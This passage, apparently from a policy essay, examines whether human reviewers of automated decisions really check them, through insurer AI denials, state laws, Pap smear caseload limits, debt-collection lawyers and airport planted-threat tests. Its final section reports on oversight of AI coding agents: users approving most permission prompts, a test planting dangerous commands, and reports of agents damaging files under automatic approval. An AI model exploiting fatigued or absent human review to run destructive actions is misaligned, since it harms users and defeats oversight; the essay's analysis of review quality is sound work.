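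The other large lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. Families of two dead patients were among those who sued in Minnesota in November 2023. Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states. The plaintiffs allege that the company cut off care when the estimated time ran out, against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

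In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. Like Cigna, UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Georgetown Law's page tracking the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, lists an order of 9 March 2026 on the patients' demand for more documents. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, writes that the company has had to turn over internal information, which could show what staff did with the estimates. As in the Cigna case, the evidence that would settle the matter isn't yet public.

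The widely known claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on appeals. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) says the patients allege that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed when someone appealed. But very few people appeal. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna puts the share of policyholders who do at roughly 0.2%. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, though it could still be scandalously high.

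Review time would be weaker evidence against nH Predict than against PxDx. An employee could spend an hour on a patient's file and still follow the software, if managers expect it. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth's subsidiary had told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of about five hours. Such a target takes away the reviewer's authority to depart from the prediction, however long the review lasts.

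### The state laws that followed

California reacted with SB 1120, the statute that reserves medical-necessity denials to licensed clinicians. It added detailed rules for software to the older requirement that Drozd applied. Other states have passed their own versions. They differ in what they ask of the human and in what they let the regulator see:

| Law | In force | Rule on who decides | What it gives the regulator |
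| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed professional must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Access to inspect the software |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly | Power to audit and inspect its use at any time |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | Inspection, and quarterly reports on whether software was used in denials |
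| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Disclosure that the insurer uses AI |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement | No special duty to report on AI |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy with nominal sign-off, because an insurer can say that the doctor's approval was a second basis for the denial. Arizona's is the hardest, at least on paper, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds hasn't reviewed them individually. The rule also applies whether the recommendation came from AI, a simple list or a colleague. California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's argument that PxDx isn't AI wouldn't help it there.

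Texas and Maryland give regulators more access. Texas inspectors can examine an insurer's system without waiting for a complaint, which matters because so few patients appeal. Maryland's reports show where insurers use software, but an insurer that reports "software used, doctor decided" for every denial gives the regulator very little useful information.

None of the five laws sets a minimum review time or makes insurers regularly report how many denials each doctor signs. That seems a serious omission, because these counts are hard to explain away and easy to collect; Cigna already compiled them monthly. A state could require every insurer to report the number of medical-necessity denials each doctor signs and the hours spent on them, then inspect those with the least time per denial. A fixed limit on daily cases, like the one for laboratories that read Pap smears, would go further.

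The laws also leave out many patients. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them, and federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. States also have little power to regulate Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 wouldn't have stopped nH Predict. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances.

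No state seems to have published a penalty under any of the five laws so far, and two of them have been in force for less than a year. Becker's *Cigna in the headlines* reports that Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and required it to stop automatic downcoding, which means paying a doctor's bill as if it were for a cheaper service. That case has nothing to do with PxDx, but for comparison, the fine is about a thirtieth of what Cigna expected to save each year by adding one nerve test to its PxDx list.

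The federal government is running its own experiment, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which started in January 2026 and is due to run for six years in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality, so they can make money from refusals and save money by paying for less of the clinicians' time. The same incentive made PxDx attractive. Medicare has an advantage over the states because it hires the companies and can write reporting duties into their contracts. It could require each clinician's refusals and hours every month and calculate the average time per refusal without waiting for a lawsuit.

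## Pap smear laboratories and debt-collection lawyers: limits on a reviewer's caseload

In the United States, nobody may examine more than 100 Pap smears by hand in 24 hours. A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist, or screener, checks under a microscope for signs of cancer or precancerous changes. No state sets a daily limit for the insurance doctors who sign denials, but federal law has set one for screeners since the 1990s and now also covers people who review slides with the help of AI.

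American lawyers who sign debt-collection lawsuits have no numerical limit on their caseload. Courts only expect them to be "meaningfully involved", and the federal consumer regulator has had mixed success in proving that they weren't.

### From "Pap mills" to a daily limit

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratory errors were causing Pap tests to miss many cancers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Walt Bogdanich* records that the reporter won a Pulitzer Prize the next year for his series on faulty medical testing. Congress then passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), an article critical of the law, traces it to the deaths of several women from cervical cancer after high-volume laboratories, or "Pap mills", had wrongly reported their smears as normal.

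Patients could hardly have discovered these errors themselves. A pathologist also looks at any slide the screener finds abnormal, but normal results usually go out without a second check. A woman with a normal result has no reason to ask for a second opinion until she falls ill. Inspectors can find such errors much earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Closed by State Told to Pay for New Pap Tests* reports that inspectors in California found one laboratory had misdiagnosed 21% of its Pap smears.

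Three professional societies opposed CLIA. Cytologists argued that the laboratories responsible for the errors weren't accredited, implying that accreditation would have been enough. Other opponents warned that the new rules would raise the price of the test and keep vulnerable women from getting it. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) used a simulation to examine that argument. It is a serious objection to any caseload limit, because a woman who can't afford the test won't be screened.

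Federal regulators began enforcing the law in September 1992. By the end of 1994, they had closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). That was less than 1% of the certified laboratories.

### How the limit works

A Pap smear screener may examine at most 100 slides a day, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide over eight hours. The number came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* by Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A screener who spends only four hours at the microscope may examine at most 50 slides, but one who works for twelve hours still has to stop at 100.

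The limit applies to a screener's total across all employers. Otherwise, someone could read 100 slides in the morning and another 100 for a second employer in the evening. *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires screeners to record their hours and the number of slides they examine each day, including those for other employers.

The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Under the regulation, quoted in Roberson (2012), the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". An inspector could roughly check this from the daily totals. If six screeners with different experience all log between 98 and 100 slides every day, the supervisor probably hasn't set meaningful individual limits.

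None of this shows whether a screener paid attention. To check that, a qualified colleague must re-examine at least 10% of the cases she called normal before the laboratory reports the results. Suppose she calls 95 slides normal each day and 1% of those calls are wrong. Her colleague re-examines nine or ten of the slides a day and, if he catches every error, finds one about every two weeks. In six months he would find about 12, compared with about 60 if 5% of her calls were wrong. These counts are enough to identify a bad screener but too small to rank two good ones. Her colleague also knows that she has already called these slides normal, which may make him less careful.

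Screeners must also pass a yearly proficiency test, in which they have up to two hours to examine ten slides. That is 12 minutes per slide, two and a half times what the daily limit guarantees, and they know they are being tested. The test can therefore show that a screener is competent, but not that she is as careful in her routine work.

Inspectors mostly enforce the workload rule by checking paperwork. In 2024 they cited laboratories that lacked proper procedures for setting individual limits, reducing them for shorter shifts, or recording each screener's slides and hours. An inspector can establish such a breach without knowing whether any diagnosis was wrong.

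### Half a slide for a machine-selected view

In 2003 the FDA approved Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, which chooses the parts of a slide that a screener looks at. It picks 22 fields of view under the microscope (Faison 2012). If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as normal without looking at the rest. Otherwise, she examines the whole slide.

The FDA initially let a screener examine 200 slides a day with this system, and 170 with a competing product it approved five years later, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. These limits came from studies that recorded how many slides screeners finished in a day, but not how long they spent on each. The 200-slide limit also included slides that needed a full examination, so a screener with many suspicious slides had the same limit as one with hardly any.

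Laboratories counted these slides inconsistently, and in 2010 the FDA told them to weight each slide by the type of review it gets. A full manual review counts as one slide, a review of only the machine-selected fields as half a slide, and both together as one and a half. A screener's daily total may not exceed 100. If a share *f* of the slides needs both reviews, each slide counts as 0.5 + *f* on average, so a screener can examine at most 100 / (0.5 + *f*) slides a day.

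| Slides that also get a full review | Average count per slide | Most slides in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 200 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 153 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 125 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |

The weights are a clear improvement on the flat limit because they reserve more time for suspicious slides. But every full review uses up the allowance for two further slides, so a laboratory that is paid per slide would prefer its screeners to find the 22 fields normal. The Home Office's rule that only rejections need an explanation creates a similar incentive to agree with the software.

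The screener also sees less of the slide when she uses the software. If it leaves out the only abnormal cells, she can spend ten minutes on the selected fields and still miss them.

Gutierrez reported that the CDC had timed 102 screeners to check the weights. For slides they examined entirely by hand, the median time was close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit implies. If regulators based the limit on the 75th-percentile time instead, they might have to lower it. He proposed that the system calculate each screener's weights from her recent work, within a range taken from the CDC data. A fast screener would then be allowed more slides. However, a screener could raise her limit by rushing for a few weeks, and the fixed range would only partly prevent that.

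The FDA used the simpler weights again when it authorised Hologic's Genius system in January 2024. Genius scans the whole slide, and an AI model selects cells and cell clusters for a screener to review on a monitor. The FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* (2024) describes a gallery of 30 images, with another 30 available on request. The screener can also view any other part of the scanned slide, and if she is still unsure, she must examine the glass slide under a microscope.

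The instructions in Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) count each AI-assisted case as half a slide toward a daily limit of 100. A screener may therefore review at most 200 cases in a day of at least eight hours, or one every 2.4 minutes. A case she also reviews under the microscope counts as one and a half slides, so 180 cases reviewed only on the monitor and six reviewed both ways total 99 slides. CLIA requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices, so this is already a binding caseload limit for people who review AI output.

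### Does accuracy fall before the limit?

Professional societies have argued for a much lower workload than the law allows. Elsheikh (2012) presented recommendations from an American Society of Cytopathology task force to the federal advisory committee on laboratories. The task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted with the FDA's weights, and that nobody screen for more than seven hours of an eight-hour shift. At both limits, a screener would have six minutes per slide. The task force also recommended a full manual review of at least 15% of slides.

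Some of the evidence came from machine-assisted screening. A 2010 study by Elsheikh and colleagues, cited by Birdsong (2012), found that accuracy fell significantly when screeners examined more than 100 slides a day with the ThinPrep system. The legal limit at the time was 200. The task force's recommended limit of 70 weighted slides fits this finding well, since it corresponds to about 107 actual slides if 15% get a full review. The FDA's weights would still allow 153.

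Hologic's own data seem to suggest otherwise. In the clinical study of Genius, 12 screeners reviewed 1,994 cases between them, with median review times ranging from 46 to 148 seconds. The fastest screener recognised 92.3% of the abnormal slides and 93.8% of the normal ones. The slowest recognised 98.0% of the abnormal slides but only 72.6% of the normal ones. Across all 12 screeners, Hologic found almost no relationship between review time and the share of abnormal slides recognised.

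However, this compares different people. A skilled screener may be both fast and accurate, but could still miss more if her employer made her work twice as fast. The screeners also weren't working on the study full time, so the data are weak evidence of how accurately someone reads her 180th case of the day. Between 31% and 39% of the study's cases were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, where long runs of normal slides make it easier to stop looking carefully.

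The same study does show that screeners can work well with the AI system. With it, they and the pathologists recognised 81.5% of the slides with severe precancerous changes or cancer, compared with 74.0% by hand, although they raised more false alarms. The results varied greatly between laboratories. The share of these slides recognised rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one laboratory and fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another. A laboratory therefore can't assume its screeners will do better with the software, and has to measure their accuracy itself.

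A limit can also be too low, because screeners are scarce and a backlog delays diagnoses. New York's limit is stricter than the federal one: 80 Pap smears a day, or 96 for a screener with documented accuracy. In August 2026 the state proposed raising it to 100 and dropping the special approvals, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). To reach the maximum, screeners would have to spend eight hours examining smears, not just work an eight-hour day.

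Gill (2012) told the advisory committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that adjusting the numbers alone wouldn't be enough. This seems right, because the limit controls how much time a screener can spend on a slide, but the quality of her reading also depends on her training and how well the laboratory checks her work.

### A lawyer with 138,000 lawsuits

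A lawyer who signs a debt-collection lawsuit in the United States implies that he has looked into the case. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to falsely imply that a communication comes from an attorney. Some courts have read this as requiring a lawyer to review the consumer's file or exercise professional judgement about the debt, but they haven't said how long that takes. According to Collection Advisor's *Requirements Based on the Hanna Consent Order*, a court in an earlier case held that four seconds was not enough but didn't explain what would have been.

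In July 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, alleging that automated processes and non-lawyer staff produced the firm's lawsuits. JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill* reports that, according to the complaint, the firm filed more than 350,000 lawsuits between 2009 and 2013 with only eight to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent more than a minute on each case. One lawyer signed about 138,000 lawsuits in two years.

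The firm strongly denied the allegations, according to the Washington Examiner's *US consumer bureau sues debt-collection law firm*. But the number of signatures alone is strong evidence for them. Signing 138,000 lawsuits over about 500 working days means signing 276 a day, almost three times the number of slides a screener may examine by hand in a day. A lawyer who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than two minutes for each lawsuit.

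The firm's overall average looks much less suspicious, at roughly 20 to 40 lawsuits per lawyer per working day, which would leave 12 to 24 minutes for each one. A regulator who asked only for the number of lawsuits and lawyers might have concluded that the lawyers had time for a short review. CLIA avoids this problem by counting each individual's slides.

Most of the Georgia lawsuits ended in default judgments, according to the trade site insideARM, so the consumer lost automatically by not answering. As with a Pap smear read as normal, nobody else was likely to check the case after the first reviewer signed off. The bureau also alleged that when consumers did challenge the firm, it dropped more than 40,000 lawsuits it couldn't substantiate.

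The case never went to trial. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016), the firm agreed to a $3.1 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. The penalty came to about $9 per lawsuit. The order also sets out what the lawyer responsible for a lawsuit must do before filing it:

- log into the consumer's account, so that the software records the access
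- review original documents that show the consumer's name, part of the account number, the amount and, for contract claims, the terms
- confirm that the debt isn't too old to sue over or subject to bankruptcy proceedings, and that the consumer's identity and address are correct
- certify in writing or in the software that the lawsuit complies with the order

This list is much more specific than "meaningfully involved", and each item could give an investigator evidence. But it sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of lawsuits. A lawyer could open the file, glance at the documents and certify everything in 20 seconds, and the bureau would still have a complete set of records. The order also lets the lawyer confirm the debt's age and the consumer's address by any method that has proved reliable, which could include software.

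### Why the bureau lost against Weltman

In April 2017 the bureau brought a similar case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm, this time over demand letters rather than lawsuits. The firm had sent 4.2 million of them in a little over six years, or about 2,700 every working day, on letterhead with "Attorneys at Law" under its name.

The firm did not claim that a lawyer had read each file. Software loaded the creditors' data, outside companies removed consumers who shouldn't get a letter, and the rest received one within two or three days. No lawyer made a professional judgement about whether a particular debt was valid before the letter went out. On these facts alone, one would expect the bureau to win.

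Judge Donald Nugent ruled for the firm after a four-day trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018) agrees with an advisory jury that the bureau hadn't proved a lack of meaningful involvement. Lawyers had vetted the creditors, written the letter templates, chosen the criteria for removing consumers and supervised the staff. Nugent counted all of this as involvement in the debt-collection process, and wrote that there is no specific test for meaningful involvement.

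The advisory jury had also found the letters misleading, but Nugent rejected this finding. The letters were true on their face because a law firm had sent them, and they carried the firm's name, not an individual lawyer's. They didn't mention legal action or claim that anyone had reviewed the account. Nugent also saw no evidence that the firm's status had influenced anyone's decision to pay. The firm had handed over more than a million recorded phone calls, and the bureau cited none of them as evidence of confusion or harm.

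The bureau relied on a survey of 634 people instead. Of those who read the original letter, 40% thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, but so did 20% of those who read a version that described the firm as "collection services". Nugent didn't find the survey expert credible. Under questioning, he had said he was "meaningfully involved" in the survey because he had supervised the people who recruited participants and programmed it. The firm had made a similar argument in its own defence.

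It also hurt the bureau that Richard Cordray, its director at the time of the lawsuit, had hired the firm when he was Ohio's attorney general. The firm had collected the state's debts using substantially similar letters and the same procedures.

The outcomes differed partly because Hanna settled, so no court decided whether a minute per lawsuit was enough. The documents also differed. Hanna's lawyers individually signed lawsuits, and a lawyer who signs a lawsuit takes responsibility for a particular claim against a particular person. Weltman's letters only asked for payment, and the firm required a lawyer to review the account before it sued anyone. Such a letter has less serious consequences than a lawsuit, so it seems reasonable to require less of the lawyer.

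Still, Nugent's reasoning would be dangerous in a law on automated decisions. Any deployer can say that its managers chose the software, set the thresholds and wrote the procedures. The hypothetical lender could say this about all 5,000 applications a day, even if it dismissed its three clerks. Cigna argues similarly that its coverage policies already contain the medical evidence. To be effective, a legal cap on AI decisions has to explicitly require human involvement in the individual decision.

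### Setting a limit for people who review AI output

A laboratory can't use Weltman's defence, because CLIA counts the slides each person examined. Even excellent procedures written by the director don't allow a screener to examine a 101st slide by hand. An inspector can prove a breach from two columns of numbers, without deciding what "meaningful" means. If Georgia had allowed lawyers to sign at most 100 collection lawsuits a day, the lawyer who signed 138,000 in two years would have exceeded the limit by about 88,000.

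A vague standard does have the advantage that it can cover cases the legislature didn't foresee. insideARM's *Jury Reaches Verdict in CFPB Case Against Collection Law Firm* asks whether a meaningful review takes 30 seconds, five minutes or two hours, and any of these could be right. A single number gives a simple file too much time or a complicated one too little. Weighting files by complexity can reduce this problem. A lender's clerk might have a limit of 48 points a day, with one point for an ordinary application and three for one from a self-employed applicant with several sources of income.

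Someone then has to set the weights, and the manufacturer is a bad choice. Hologic can sell its system more easily if each case counts as half a slide, and it supplied the study that supports this count. The FDA at least reviews such evidence before the product goes on sale. A lender that buys or builds its own software would have no such agency to convince, so it could classify nearly all its applications as simple. A regulator would therefore have to set the weights, for instance by timing independent reviewers on a sample of files.

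A caseload limit doesn't stop a clerk from approving her 48 files in the first minute of the day. But it makes this much less profitable for the lender, which still has to employ more than 100 clerks for its 5,000 applications. The lender would save money from rushed reviews only if it gave the clerks other work, so the limit should depend on the hours they actually spend reviewing, as it does in the laboratories. A regulator would also need someone else to re-examine a share of the approved files. If the lender hires freelance reviewers through an agency, the regulator would need their totals across all clients.

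The aim of a limit also affects how it should change as AI improves. Regulators judge Genius by how many abnormal slides the screener and the software find together. If a future version were so accurate that screeners needed only ten seconds per case, it would make sense to let them review far more than 200 a day, because patients want the right diagnosis. But the screeners would then contribute very little to that diagnosis. A law meant to keep decisions in human hands can't use the same test, because it would require less human time per case as the software improved.

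## Airport screening: planting errors to test whether a reviewer is looking

A caseload limit gives a reviewer time to look at each case but doesn't ensure that she does. Pap smear laboratories have a second person re-examine some of the slides the first called normal, but this can only find errors that happen to be there. Airport security tests reviewers more directly, with software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts.

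### Fake guns in real bags

*Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which keeps screeners alert by showing them fictional weapons at random throughout a shift. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again with the fake image removed. If not, the bag gets a further inspection, such as a search by hand.

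This gives each screener a hit rate, the share of projected weapons she caught. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) cites typical rates of 80% to 90%, and found 88% at the European airport it studied. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum rate needs additional training, and at many airports she must also pass an image test before screening again. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

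A high hit rate would mean little if screeners were only good at spotting fakes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined this with four years of data from one airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected images. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the 1,184 attempts analysed, a lower rate than for projected images.

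Still, screeners who did better with the fakes also did better with the real items. Those whose hit rate on the fakes was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, which would lift a 79% chance to about 85%. An authority can therefore use the scores to compare screeners, but it shouldn't expect someone with a score of 90% to catch 90% of real weapons.

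### Why accurate software is hard to review

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images somewhat like baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got similar results with volunteers who looked for tools among toys, birds and fruit. Volunteers missed 10% of the tools when half the images held one, and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 4% and 10%, respectively, because they had often noticed the tool just after answering "no" out of habit. A lender could similarly let clerks take back an approval for a few minutes, though the study had only ten people in each group.

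Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explained errors in radiology, where readers spend much longer on each image. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than when six of them reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer.

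*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from anything else didn't reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

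Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in at least 2% of images, but serious errors in good software could be much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

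Checking a loan file differs from searching a picture, so these figures may not carry over. But the hypothetical lender's clerks would face the same shortage of errors. A clerk who properly reviews 48 files a day meets a wrong recommendation about once every four days if the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, and about once a month if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. She could easily get used to agreeing. Her employer would also have very few real errors by which to judge her, a problem that also makes override rates hard to interpret. Planted errors solve this second problem because the tester knows exactly how many there were to catch.

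Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In the experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. This seems to be because the extra trials made targets feel more common. The benefit was largest for real targets that resembled the planted ones.

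Not every study found an advantage. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes earlier tests of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

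Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right increases the effect of rarity, probably because they keep hearing that nothing was there. A lender might therefore tell clerks when they miss a planted error, but not after every correct approval. It should also run the test all year, because if clerks look harder when they expect planted errors, a one-month test will overstate how carefully they work the rest of the year.

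### What 29 out of 29 proves

Suppose a clerk catches a share *r* of all errors, planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and each catch is independent of the others. Her chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row is then *r* to the power of *n*. A clerk who catches 90% of errors has a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of catching 29 in a row. If a clerk catches 29 out of 29, it is therefore reasonable to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that her true rate is above 90%. Catching 28 out of 28 is not quite enough, because a clerk with a 90% rate has a 5.2% chance of doing so, which is just above the 5% threshold.

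| Catch rate to support | Planted errors she must catch without a miss |
| --- | --- |
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

Good reviewers often fail this test. A clerk who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. If the tester allows one miss, she needs to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same conclusion. Failing the test also doesn't prove that her rate is below 90%. She would have to miss at least seven of the 29 for bad luck to be a similarly unlikely explanation, so one to six misses leave the question open.

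It takes far fewer planted errors to expose a clerk who only signs off than to show that a clerk is careful. A clerk who catches 90% of errors has a 1% chance of missing two in a row and a 0.1% chance of missing three. If 1% of the lender's 5,000 daily files contained a planted error, each of its three clerks would get about two an hour. If none of them were checking files, an inspector who arrived in the morning could have strong evidence against all three by lunchtime. It would take about 12 weeks to show that a careful clerk with 48 files a day should pass.

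The lender could get a result faster by pooling all its clerks' answers, but a pooled score can hide the worst clerks. If 90 clerks catch every error and ten approve everything unread, the office scores 90%. Ranking individual clerks requires more data than the table suggests. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see roughly 100 projected images before about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend at least 80% if a score has consequences for the screener. Reaching that level took 214 images on average, so a clerk shouldn't lose her job over a few missed test cases.

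The tester also has to count how often a clerk rejects correct recommendations, because a clerk who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Buser and colleagues couldn't do this for the screeners, because the airport's system didn't separate false alarms from justified searches for things like large bottles of liquid.

### Who should plant the errors

A firm that tests itself can plant obvious errors, warn its clerks or repeat the test until it gets a good result. An office whose true catch rate is 90% has a 38% chance of catching all 29 planted errors at least once in ten attempts. Britain requires threat image projection for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ, a defence contractor, says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it creates and manages the images. A financial regulator could likewise appoint a contractor to write the test files,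 choose when they appear and send it the results directly. The lender would still have to connect the test to its software, so the contractor should check that nothing on the clerk's screen reveals the test.

Realistic test cases are hard to make. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie implausibly on top of a small purse. Such problems affected 65% of the images with a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag.

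Screeners can also learn to recognize the test images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two types of X-ray machine had about 1,000 images, with every item shown from four angles. The average screener saw 345 projected images every six months, enough to see each item more than once a year. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening rather than familiarity with the images. They suggest replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

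The best errors to plant at the lender would be mistakes its software has already made, with the names and amounts changed. The contractor should vary the type of error, because if every planted error is a misread salary, clerks may learn to check salaries and overlook a refusal based on an applicant's nationality.

A test must also never harm a real applicant. The system can use an invented applicant, but it must then block any letter, payment or report to a credit agency. Or it can show the clerk a wrong recommendation on a real file, discard her answer, and then ask her to decide again with the original recommendation, as the airport does with its bags. Fifty test files a day at ten minutes each take up only about one clerk's working day.

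A regulator could also copy the airport's covert tests by submitting fictitious applications through the lender's website. Neither the clerks nor their managers would know which applications were fake. But the regulator couldn't make the software give a wrong recommendation, so it would have to submit many applications to learn much about the reviewers.

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a reviewer has the authority to change anything. When a screener suspects a real weapon, her decision triggers an inspection, but when a clerk flags a planted error, a manager may overrule her. Or the clerk may notice the error and say nothing because of a target, like the one for nursing-home stays at UnitedHealth's subsidiary. The tester should therefore follow each planted case until the letter would go out. The regulator should also ask what happened to the clerks' objections in real cases.

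### People who approve AI agents' actions

Software developers now do much the same thing as the lender's clerks. They use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and often have to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

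An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

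Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose command might delete a customer database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session fits both fatigue and the rare-target effect, although people who sat through 50 prompts may also have been less careful to begin with. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't determine from the study how many of them were consistently good reviewers.

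In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. Repeatedly approving the same request may therefore reflect fatigue rather than growing trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and that agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it.

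Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who use its coding agent allow every command that begins with "python", which can run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved automatic approval.

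In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Even a careful reviewer will miss a planted error that the screen doesn't show. A low catch rate can therefore be the fault of whoever designed the screen, and a regulator should check the design before blaming the staff.

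Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more correction, but they also give the user a whole decision to think about, while a single command is often too small to be worth the interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Approval rates don't count those interruptions, so they can understate how much people supervise.

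### When checking means redoing the work

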